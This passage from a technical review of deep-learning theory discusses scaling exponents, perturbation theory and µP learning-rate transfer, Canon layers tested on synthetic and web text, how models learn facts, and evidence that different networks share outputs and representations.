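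Repeated text may also matter. Cagnetta and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss, so the supply of distinct text was the main limit. In a single pass, more text also means more training steps, and Liu and Gore argue that the number of steps is the real limit. Both exponents could then be correct and describe different limits. But if each limit simply added its own term to the loss, the term with the smaller exponent would dominate at large D, and improvement in single-pass training should eventually slow to the rate set by the text.

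Liu and Gore suggest another reconciliation, in which the statistics of the text set the exponent early in training, while the model's predictions are still uncertain, and the softmax sets it later. The loss curve would then get steeper over time. A sum of falling power laws cannot get steeper, so one mechanism would have to replace the other. The suggestion also does not fit well with Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, in which every model trained for many passes.

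The two-layer models match neither prediction, although they were trained on fresh text and Barkeshli and colleagues subtracted E. The 0.41 comes from training with the µP rules, and the 0.51 from training with the standard method and a different context length and batch size. The training method can therefore change α_D even when the kind of text stays the same.

### An experiment that could decide

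The clearest test would be to train one architecture by one method on several collections of text whose statistics predict different exponents. Researchers would train every model only on fresh text, with the same learning-rate schedule, and estimate E the same way for each collection. If the text sets the exponents, they should differ by the predicted amounts. If universality holds, they should all be about 1/3, and only the coefficients should differ.

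TinyStories and WikiText are a poor pair for this test because their predicted exponents differ by only 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of about 0.028. Text from artificial grammars would be better, because the experimenter can set γ and β independently.

The amounts of data must also cover a wide enough range. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (Kirkley, 2026) derives the smallest difference in exponents that any analysis can detect, using cities and animals as examples. For independent errors, this limit is twice the noise level divided by the square root of Σ(x − x̄)², where x is the logarithm of the city's or animal's size and x̄ is the average of x.

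Suppose researchers train language models on eight amounts of text from each of two collections, and the reducible loss varies randomly by 5%. If the largest amount is 10 times the smallest, they can only detect differences between the two exponents of about 0.066 or more, which is too coarse to separate TinyStories from WikiText. If the largest amount is 1,000 times the smallest, they can detect a difference of 0.022. These figures assume that E is known exactly, and estimating it would make differences harder to detect.

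A second set of runs could separate the effect of training time from that of the amount of text. Researchers would keep the text fixed and train for longer, then keep the number of steps fixed and vary how much of the text is new. Liu and Gore expect more steps on reused text to keep lowering the loss if the text is varied enough. On Cagnetta and colleagues' account, the loss should stop falling once the model has learned every correlation that stands out from the noise in that text.

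## Whether perturbation theory describes networks in use

Liu and Gore's formula for the loss has a term proportional to 1/n, where n is the network's width, and they fitted its coefficient to trained models. Roberts and Yaida try to calculate such corrections from the definition of the network. Their calculation is useful for real models only if the corrections stay small during training.

### The ratio of depth to width

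GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, so its depth-to-width ratio ℓ/n is about 0.008. In a deep linear network with this ratio, the average squared signal would vary between random initializations by about 12%, and first-order perturbation theory would describe most of its statistics well. Experiments on untrained networks also support the theory. *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields* (Carmo Terin, 2025) found that multilayer perceptrons of finite width become unstable where the infinite-width theory predicts.

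A transformer's attention operation has a less favourable ratio, because it is split into parallel parts called heads, each with a share of the width. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (Dinan, Yaida and Zhang, 2023) finds that the corrections to a head's statistics are of order 1 over the width of the head. One of the paper's models has width 768 and 12 heads, so each head has width 64 and the corrections are of order 1/64 instead of 1/768.

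Even when the corrections start small, a high learning rate can make them large. Consider again the network f = (1/√n) Σ u_i v_i, now with a target of 0 and steps of finite size. One step of gradient descent gives

new f = (1 − ηH + η²f²/n) f

new H = H − (4 − ηH) ηf²/n

where H is the tangent kernel and η the learning rate. At infinite width the terms with 1/n vanish, H stays constant, and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηH. If H = 2 and η = 1.25, this factor is −1.5, so f grows forever. At finite width f grows only until f² is comparable with n. The neglected terms then lower H, and training settles down.

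| Width n | Largest size of f, starting from 1 | Reached at step | H at the end, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 7 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 320 | 16 | 1.03 |

Making the network a thousand times wider only delays the change in H. Theorists call this the catapult mechanism, and it helped explain the edge of stability.

Long training on a lot of data is another difficulty. Dinan and colleagues trained a model of width 768 for 93,600 steps on 1.28 million photographs. The usual infinite-width limits keep the number of steps and the dataset fixed as the width n grows, whereas developers normally increase the data along with the size of the model.

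### Lazy and rich scaling

Whether ℓ/n is the right measure depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. Roberts and Yaida use neural-tangent scaling, in which the last layer's weights start at a typical size of 1/√n. The main alternative starts them at 1/n and raises the learning rate to compensate. The output is then almost zero at first, and the inner weights must move much further to produce the right answers.

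Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference by training a network of width 200 to imitate one with three neurons. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons, which is rich training. When they multiplied it by 30 at the same width, the weights hardly moved although the loss fell, which is lazy training.

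The maximal update parameterization, µP, extends the rich scaling to every layer of a deep network. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connects it to neural-tangent scaling through a number s, which is 0 for neural-tangent scaling and 1 for µP. He finds that the tangent kernel changes during training by an amount proportional to

ℓ/n^(1−s)

For a network of GPT-3's shape, the formula gives 0.008 at s = 0, 0.87 at s = 1/2 and 96 at s = 1. Yaida derived it for multilayer perceptrons, so these values only illustrate how strongly the result depends on s. At s = 1 the result no longer depends on width, so widening the network does not make the changes small, and one cannot truncate the expansion after a few terms.

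Supporters of µP therefore start from its own infinite-width limit, in which networks already learn features. Theorists can calculate 1/n corrections to this limit too, but µP's supporters think finite width mostly adds error.

### Why one learning rate suits many widths

The best-known practical success of µP is learning-rate transfer from small models to large ones. Yang and colleagues (2022) trained transformers of several widths on Wikipedia text. With the standard settings, the best learning rate fell as the width increased, but under µP it stayed nearly constant.

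The reasoning behind µP is simple for AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, which changes every weight by about the same amount in a step. A hidden neuron adds up n signals. If all its weight changes line up with those signals, its sum changes by n times as much as one weight does, so the learning rate must fall as 1/n. The embedding layer only looks up the entry for one token, so it has no sum over n. Its learning rate therefore doesn't need to fall, though the standard settings in the comparison below do lower it.

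| | Standard | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, embedding table | 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate, normalization layers | 1/n | constant |
| Variance of the last layer's starting weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Attention scores divided by (d = width of a head) | √d | d |

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) doubt that the theory explains why it works. The theory assumes that training takes few steps relative to the network's width, that the dataset is fixed, and that weight changes line up fully with the signals. Real training violates all three assumptions. Transfer also requires warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate that the theory leaves out.

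They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences in the table. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to make the standard settings transfer about as well as µP, and lowering it in µP brought back unstable training. The other three changes contributed little. As the width grew, the loss under µP also became less sensitive, after rescaling, to small errors in the learning rate. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made the losses easier to predict but made transfer less robust when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed.

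Simon and colleagues cite other work suggesting that transfer succeeds because the best settings depend mostly on a few statistics that stabilize quickly as the width grows. The two explanations are compatible, since a slow embedding table could be preventing those statistics from stabilizing under the standard settings. Neither explanation follows from the infinite-width limit alone, because the limit does not determine how quickly a finite network approaches it.

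### The effective theory of transformers

Dinan and colleagues reached a similar recommendation three years earlier by extending Roberts and Yaida's approach to transformers. They calculated how the sizes of the signals and gradients change through each block, at leading order in 1/n. For AdamW, their neural-tangent scaling makes the embeddings' learning rate n times that of the hidden layers, the same ratio as in µP.

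Dinan and colleagues tested neural-tangent scaling on an image classifier with 86 million parameters, tuning each scaling separately and running it with three random seeds. It gave better accuracy and fewer sudden jumps in the loss than a single learning rate for all parameters. They attribute the gain to a roughly thousandfold increase in the learning rate of the parameters that encode position. Of the four methods they tried, a hybrid of neural-tangent scaling and µP did best, and µP did worst.

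In a language model with 405 million parameters, the standard settings did slightly better than neural-tangent scaling. In one with 2.7 billion, neural-tangent scaling lowered the loss faster, but Dinan and colleagues stopped training after 15,000 steps and did not tune either version.

Embeddings should learn faster under both lazy and rich scaling, so the benefit of this doesn't favour either theory. The theories differ in how learning rates should change with width. Neural-tangent scaling lowers the embedding and hidden-layer rates by a further factor of √n, while µP does not. The nearly constant optimum that Yang and colleagues found favours µP on this point. The image experiments don't test this difference, because every model had the same width.

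Dinan and colleagues also left out the finite-width corrections, which they say would have made their paper four times as long. Their experiments therefore test only the leading-order theory of a transformer, and the 1/n corrections remain to be worked out.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Weather forecasters solve equations for a continuous atmosphere on a grid of points, and a finer grid brings the answer closer to the exact solution. Many theorists similarly think of practical neural networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Under this view, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, a finite size generally worsens performance but saves data, memory and computation.

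To falsify the hypothesis, someone would have to show that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Feature learning does not qualify, because µP provides it at infinite width, even though the networks in Roberts and Yaida's account learn features only when ℓ/n is above zero.

The hypothesis is still imprecise, partly because there are several infinite limits to choose from. Signals change smoothly through a very deep residual network if each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/ℓ, but wander randomly if it shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Simon and colleagues cite *Don't be lazy* (2025) as evidence that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions in the two cases, and they do not know which limit matters more. An infinitely large model with a fixed dataset also cannot reproduce how loss scales with model size, so a theory of scaling laws probably has to let the model and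 the data grow together.

### Agreement early, drift later

The hypothesis implies that sufficiently wide networks should behave alike. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tests this by comparing the loss, the predictions on individual examples and the internal signals of µP networks of different widths. The widest network serves as a stand-in for an infinite one.

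Early in training, wide networks agreed on all of these. How wide they had to be to keep agreeing depended on the task.

| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M images | one pass | about 128 |
| ImageNet photographs | four passes | about 512 |
| WikiText-103 articles | one pass | about 4,000 |

On the two harder tasks, narrower networks fell behind the others as training went on, starting with the narrowest. GPT-3 is three times as wide as the WikiText-103 networks needed to be, but it trained on thousands of times more text, so this result does not show that GPT-3 was close to its infinite-width limit.

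Part of the gap between finite and infinite networks is random, because different starting weights lead to different outputs, with a variance proportional to 1/n. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes this part. But an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, and at small widths this systematic gap was much larger than the random part.

Vyas and colleagues traced the systematic gap in a simple lazy network. Narrowing the network hardly changed how fast it learned each pattern, but shifted more of the task into patterns that are learned slowly. A small, constant difference of this kind can be hard to see early in training and clear later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast part of the loss falls as e^(−2t) and a slow part as e^(−0.02t), and that the slow part makes up 10% of the task for a wide network and 12% for a narrow one. At t = 0.1 the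 narrow network's loss is only 0.4% higher. By t = 5 the fast part has almost gone, and the narrow network's loss is 20% higher.

The strongest evidence against a perturbative description is how the extra loss changes with n. First-order corrections to the rich limit predict that it falls as 1/n on every task. Late in training on ImageNet and WikiText-103, it fell as a power of n, but the exponents differed between the tasks and were clearly not 1. This result is also hard to reconcile with Liu and Gore's universal 1/n term. It does not directly test Roberts and Yaida's expansion, which starts from the lazy limit.

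Networks of different widths agreed less when the data were repeated. After many passes through 200,000 images, the training losses of the widest networks still differed, although their test losses nearly agreed. When half the labels in a smaller set were wrong, some averages of narrow networks even outperformed averages of wide ones. This benefit of finite size is hardly general, and stopping training earlier might provide it too.

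Vyas and colleagues compared widths at a fixed training time, so they make no claim about compute-optimal training, in which larger models train for longer. Loss curves collapse in compute-optimal training, which suggests that a joint limit of size and training time may exist.

### The case for small corrections

Yaida grants that µP is the only scaling that preserves feature learning when the depth is fixed, but replies to its supporters that developers can also add layers. If the depth grows in proportion to n^(1−s), where n is the width, the features change by a similar amount at every size. The depth must then double whenever the width doubles under neural-tangent scaling (s = 0), or whenever the width quadruples if s = 1/2. Perturbation theory remains usable as long as the ratio of depth to n^(1−s) stays small, whereas µP requires harder methods that do not rely on small corrections.

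Some evidence supports keeping depth and width in proportion. Liu and Gore fit Hoffmann's models and found that the best width is about 64 times the depth, an ℓ/n of 0.016, although their reasoning doesn't involve perturbation theory. Yaida doubts that one scaling is best for every problem, and the hybrid's success in the image experiments fits that view.

This reply shows that perturbation theory can describe a large network that learns features, but not that it describes the networks in use. Developers who adopt µP use the scaling at which Roberts and Yaida's expansion fails, and even the corrections to µP's own limit do not match late training.

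The theory's practical influence has come mostly from its leading order, which informs how large the starting weights should be, how learning rates should differ between layers, and how to carry settings from a small model to a large one. Dinan and colleagues say the finite-width analysis is unnecessary for these rules, but suggest it could help choose a network's shape.

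## Whether findings from synthetic text hold for ordinary language models

Vyas and colleagues tested the theory of wide networks by training realistic networks. Allen-Zhu's experiments on synthetic text need a similar check, because the language models people use are not trained only on invented biographies. A result carries over only if predicting ordinary text requires the skill that the artificial task isolates. The rest of the training must also neither teach that skill in another way nor erase it, and the effect must persist in larger models trained on more text.

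The synthetic biographies show how a finding can fail to hold for ordinary language models. A model trained on one biography of each person could hardly answer questions about them. But the web has thousands of differently worded descriptions of Abraham Lincoln, so a model trained on it may have this problem only with obscure people.

The most thoroughly tested case is a change to the architecture that Allen-Zhu proposed in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*.

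### Canon layers

A transformer moves information between tokens only through attention. Suppose a text contains "Oslo Norway", then many other words, then "Oslo" again, and the model has to predict "Norway". The model can attend from the second "Oslo" to the first, but the signals at the first contain nothing about the word that came next. Transformers usually solve this with two layers of attention. One layer copies "Oslo" into the signals at "Norway", and the next attends from the later "Oslo" to the position that holds the copy.

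A Canon layer does the local copying directly. It adds to each token's signals a weighted sum of those signals and the ones at the three tokens before:

h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

Here h_t is the list of signals at position t. Training sets the four weights separately for each signal in the list. Suppose one signal has the values 2, 0, 1 and 3 at four successive tokens, and its weights are w₀ = 0, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.2 and w₃ = 0.1. Its new value at the fourth token is 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.7.

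Canon layers are named after the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a fixed delay. In a simple copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, but a width of 16 was enough with a Canon layer. Adding Canon layers at four places in every block of a small GPT-2 increases its parameter count by less than 0.5%. Several earlier architectures included similar short-range sums, usually inside the attention step. Allen-Zhu tested them elsewhere in the network and measured their effect separately.

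### Five artificial tasks

| Task | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of arrows. Given C→A, D→B and A→D, two steps from C is D |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order |
| Capo | Store facts from biographies, each seen 100 times |
| Mano | Work out nested sums modulo 23, such as (7 × 5) + (2 − 9) = 28, which gives 5 |
| Lano | Produce strings that obey a context-free grammar |

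The model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All architectures get the same data and number of training steps, so the scores measure how quickly each one learns a skill. A low score doesn't mean the architecture could never learn it.

Canon layers helped the standard transformer on all five tasks. After training on chains of up to eight steps, the transformer without them scored near zero even on four-step questions, while the version with them got more than half of the eight-step questions right. The biggest model's accuracy on the largest Brevo problems rose from 53% to 65%. Knowledge capacity rose by 10 to 15%.

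A Canon layer can replace at most one layer of attention in the Oslo example, which is too little to explain such a gain in depth. Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to Canon layers speeding up staged learning, in which a model masters one-step questions, then two-step ones, and so on. In some runs, Canon layers made no difference to one-step questions but a large difference to longer chains. Putting them only in the first block recovered a small part of the gain.

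He also tested linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory that they update at each token. These models need less computation on long texts but cannot look back at the original tokens.

| Architecture | Effect of adding Canon layers |
|---|---|
| Transformer | two to four times as many reasoning steps |
| Transformer without position labels | from near zero to about the level of the standard transformer |
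| Gated linear attention | from one reasoning step to four |
| Mamba2 | further gains, mainly on arithmetic and grammar |
| Gated DeltaNet | slight gains |

Mamba2 has a built-in short-range sum. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2's performance dropped to that of gated linear attention, the simplest of the linear models. With Canon layers in every architecture, linear models stored about 40% more facts than transformers but could carry out only a quarter to half as many reasoning steps.

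### The check on web text

Allen-Zhu then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a common scale for university research. Most of the differences between architectures disappeared. In the conference version of the paper, Allen-Zhu reports a typical gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, while changing only the random seed moved scores by 2 to 4 points. On one test of extracting information from documents, the seed made a difference of 9 points.

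Some large effects were still visible. Canon layers greatly improved transformers without position labels and the version of gated linear attention that had no short-range sum. Linear models were worse than transformers at retrieving information from a passage. But Canon layers produced no clear gain in the standard transformer, the architecture most people use.

None of the models could answer a simple two-step question. The prompt contains three people's birth years and three statements, each that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time, and the models scored 30 to 36%, so comparing models at this scale could not confirm or refute a gain in reasoning depth.

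### Larger models

Allen-Zhu reports 64 much larger training runs in Part 4.2, a November 2026 paper. The transformer results are below, and each score is from the better of two learning rates.

| Parameters | Tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
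| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much less text the model with Canon layers needed to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score. This estimate is fairly steady for the largest model, but for the smallest model trained on a trillion tokens, it ranges from 21% to 46% when the target score moves by one point.

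An 8-billion-parameter training run costs about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. The model with Canon layers had the higher benchmark average in all eight matched pairs. If the layers had no effect and the pairs were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. The models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the comparison tests both changes together.

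The synthetic tasks had predicted several other results. Canon layers helped gated linear attention most, Gated DeltaNet about half as much and Mamba2 least. With Canon layers, an improved version of gated linear attention nearly matched an improved Gated DeltaNet, at 68.0 against 68.2 for the largest models. This last result is a weaker prediction because Allen-Zhu added Gated DeltaNet to the synthetic experiments only in a later version of Part 4.1.

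Linear models also remained weak at retrieval. When asked to repeat one of five birth years with 500 tokens of Wikipedia text mixed in, transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time and linear models 72 to 98% of the time. The standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness, and almost every linear model equalled or beat the ordinary transformer on their average score.

One prediction failed. Part 4.1 concluded that adding Canon layers never hurts a linear model, but they lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba2's MMLU score by 2 to 3 points throughout the second half of training.

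The size of the gains did not carry over either. A model that could follow chains two to four times as long in the artificial task gained about one point on ordinary benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense. On the two-step birth-year question, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat guessing, scoring about 50%, and mixing in 500 tokens of other text removed most of that advantage. The gain in reasoning depth, the most striking synthetic result, therefore remains untested on ordinary text.

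Parts 4.1 and 4.2 have the same author, so Part 4.2 is not an independent replication, although the code, results and transformers are public. Other developers have adopted similar layers. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters from Thinking Machines Lab, has four short-range sums in each layer. But Raschka points out that its release includes no experiment that isolates their effect, so Inkling's quality is not evidence that the sums help.

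### How models learn facts

Zucchet and colleagues built on the biographies in *How do language models learn facts?*, following a transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters as it learned about invented people. They tested its knowledge of each person only with wordings it had not seen used for that person.

Learning went through three phases. The model soon learned how common each answer was, for example which universities appear most often. Its loss then stayed level for a long time, at the value expected of a model that knows nothing about any individual. Only after this plateau did it begin to connect people with their own facts. The plateau ended after about

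0.43 × (number of people)^0.81

training steps, which is roughly 4,800 steps for 100,000 people. Doubling the number of people makes the plateau about 75% longer.

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during the plateau the model was learning where to direct its attention. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch but forced it to use attention patterns copied from a trained one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because they changed the attention patterns and saw learning speed up.

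The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Ordinary text is uneven in this way, so experiments in which everyone appears equally often probably exaggerate the delay. The three phases appeared with many settings and in recurrent networks as well as transformers. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the model's recall of facts about the old ones. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to include facts in the original training text, but both results come from artificial biographies.

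### Rewording real documents

Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to reword documents before training has some support from real text. Nvidia built its Nemotron-CC dataset from web pages, which it filtered for quality and partly rewrote with a language model. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens.

| Training text | Treatment | Average of 10 benchmarks |
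|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC | filtered and reworded | 60.1 |
| DCLM | filtered | 57.0 |
| FineWeb-Edu | filtered | 53.2 |

The score gap between the two collections without reworded text is larger than the gap between the better one and Nemotron-CC. Filtering alone can therefore change the score by several points, and the comparison does not show how much of Nemotron-CC's lead comes from rewording. Measuring that would require training on the same documents with and without rewording.

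The gain is also far smaller than the gain from rewording the biographies, which is expected if most of the facts in these benchmarks already appear on the web in several wordings.

### Two bits or 3.6

Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity of 2 bits per parameter seems to conflict with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025.

The two groups counted different things. Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured all the information the models retained about them. A sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, all of which count. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them and recognize the same fact in different wordings. Both figures could therefore be right, but only an experiment that applied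 both measures to the same architecture and training method could show whether this difference explains the whole gap.

We can't tell from either figure how much a commercial model knows. Capacity was lower when each fact appeared only 100 times, and many facts on the web are rarer than that. Architecture also matters at 100 appearances. Allen-Zhu notes that a mixture-of-experts model with 32 parallel parts, only a few of which process each token, may then learn only a tenth as much as an ordinary transformer.

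### Whether the choice of tasks decides the answer

A sceptic can object that whoever designs the tasks also decides which architecture wins. Linear models do better at storing facts and transformers at following chains, so the ranking depends on which matters more. The Depo task lists its arrows as pairs of neighbouring names, which seems to favour a layer that mixes neighbouring tokens. Allen-Zhu also forbids written steps, to measure what a network can do internally. A model allowed to write them down can turn a chain of eight steps into eight easy look-ups, so depth may matter less in practice than in his tests.

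One version of Depo answers the complaint about it well. Each name in that version is 5 to 7 tokens long, so a pair is much wider than the four tokens a Canon layer covers, and the gain was just as clear. Allen-Zhu replies to the other complaints that ordinary training runs at university scale are too noisy to settle anything, while his tasks separate architectures by wide margins at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost of his large runs.

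Repeated runs can average out this kind of noise, however. Suppose a benchmark average varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If two architectures are each trained n times, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of √(2/n) points, so eight runs of each are enough to detect a 1-point gap at two standard errors. By Allen-Zhu's figures for computing time, those 16 runs at the university scale would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the time needed for one 8-billion-parameter run. Averaging does not help with the two-step questions, because the models are all guessing and more runs would not reveal a difference between them.

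The argument from noise also shows only that a null result on ordinary text is weak evidence against a synthetic finding, not that the finding is right. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu goes further and suggests that the synthetic tasks are a better test of architectures than ordinary training. This is risky because results from ordinary training could then support the tasks but not count against them, since any disagreement would be held against the ordinary training.

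A fairer test would follow his own advice to developers, which is to mix simple two-step questions into ordinary training text from an early stage, so that models begin to reason while they are still acquiring knowledge. Models trained this way should do better than guessing. Researchers could then measure whether Canon layers help them follow longer chains, and could no longer attribute a lack of improvement to noise.

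## Whether different networks behave alike for a common reason

Allen-Zhu's experiments on small models matter only if larger models behave the same way. Physicists can rely on this kind of similarity, which they call universality, near a critical point, because the renormalization group shows which details of a fluid or a magnet don't matter there. If neural networks had universality, researchers could study the most convenient network and ignore the details of the rest.

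People use "universality" for three kinds of likeness between networks. In the physicist's sense, networks share scaling exponents, as Liu and Gore propose for language models. Networks may also produce the same outputs from the same inputs, or share internal representations, meaning that their internal signals arrange a set of inputs in the same way. Evidence for one kind of likeness doesn't establish the others, because networks with the same exponents can produce different outputs, and networks with the same outputs can have different internal representations.

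### The same image from the same noise

The best evidence for shared outputs comes from diffusion models. These networks are trained to estimate original photographs from noisy copies. To generate a new image, a trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. If this process adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same 10,000 noise patterns to seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including a transformer and several convolutional networks (U-Nets). They counted two images as a match if a network built to detect copies rated their similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair of models produced matching images from about 70% of the patterns. GANs and variational autoencoders, two older kinds of image generator,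 did not show this agreement.

Part of the result has an exact explanation. For noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate with the lowest training error is a weighted average of the training images. Each image's weight is proportional to e^(−d²/2σ²), where d is its distance from the noisy image. Suppose that an image is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and 1. The best estimate for a noisy value x is then

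tanh(x/σ²)

For x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.46. It does not depend on the network, so all networks that reach the lowest error give the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that large networks trained on few images come close to doing so.

However, such networks only reproduce their training images. As the training set grows, agreement between models falls, then rises again once they can generate new images. The models that generate new images have not reached the lowest training error, so the formula doesn't explain why they agree. Zhang and colleagues believe these models have learned the corresponding function for the whole population of images from which the training set came. In support, they trained a second model on images generated by a first, and the two matched on 80% of noise patterns.

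Architecture still matters for some tasks. When the models filled in missing parts of an image, outputs agreed within each family, U-Nets or transformers, but agreement between the two families was notably lower.

### Comparing internal signals

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's claim that the things we perceive are shadows of an ideal reality.

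Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so we can't compare their signals neuron by neuron. Huh and colleagues instead check which inputs each network treats as similar. They give pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they list its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that appears in both lists. Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2.

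| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | dog, cat | car, lorry | 0 |
| Car | lorry, horse | lorry, horse | 2 |
| Lorry | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.8. The score ignores how far away the neighbours are.

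Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar sets of nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues also compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using each item's 10 nearest neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

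### Correcting for chance

Some neighbours match by chance. Shuffling the captions would give an expected score of k/(n − 1), where n here is the number of items. That is 0.5 in the example above and about 0.01 for the Wikipedia pictures, so the score of 0.16 is well above chance.

Other measures have a less convenient chance level. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the sizes of the similarities between all pairs of items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for its average after shuffling. If each model's signals vary equally in p independent directions, the average for n items is p/(n − 1). For 1,024 items, this is 0.10 when p = 100 and 0.39 when p = 400. Wider models can therefore have higher CKA even if they have nothing in common.

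Depth has a similar effect. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects. They shuffle the pairing many times, find the highest score among the layers each time, and set a threshold that only about 5% of these scores exceed. Then

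corrected score = (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold)

or zero if the score is below the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CKA rises from 0.30 for small models to 0.45 for large ones, while the threshold rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The corrected score falls from 0.18 to 0.15.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how strongly each measure rose with the language model's ability.

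| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one set of signals onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that as models improve, they agree more on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

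### How much agreement survives

The shared neighbours reflect broad categories. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, so a cat's neighbours may just be the few other animals. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
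|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest only | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to scale, because the ten nearest items are much closer in a larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items, whatever the collection's size, the score was stable. But with ten neighbours, two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Models of the same kind therefore agree on fine distinctions that vision and language models do not share. With a million items and ten neighbours, the link between agreement and language ability also disappeared.

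The claim that only local structure converges is disputed too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. The overlap between trees rose with model size even after Gröger's correction, and You and colleagues take this as evidence of global agreement. However, such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. The overlap therefore mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours. The finding about distances is firmer, because when You and colleagues reduced the credit for a shared link by 63% for each 1% mismatch in length, less than 6% of the agreement remained.

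Gröger's negative result for CKA isn't settled either. In the first LLaMA family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the correction changed CKA's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. This comparison used only three model sizes, so it is weak evidence by itself. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of four families. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the signals. In the middle layers of another family, normalizing them differently reversed the trends for both CKA and shared neighbours.

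### Three explanations

Networks may be alike because their data are alike. Huh and colleagues show how this could work for a network that learns which events occur close together. In their idealized case, it represents events a and b so that

similarity = log[P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b))] + constant

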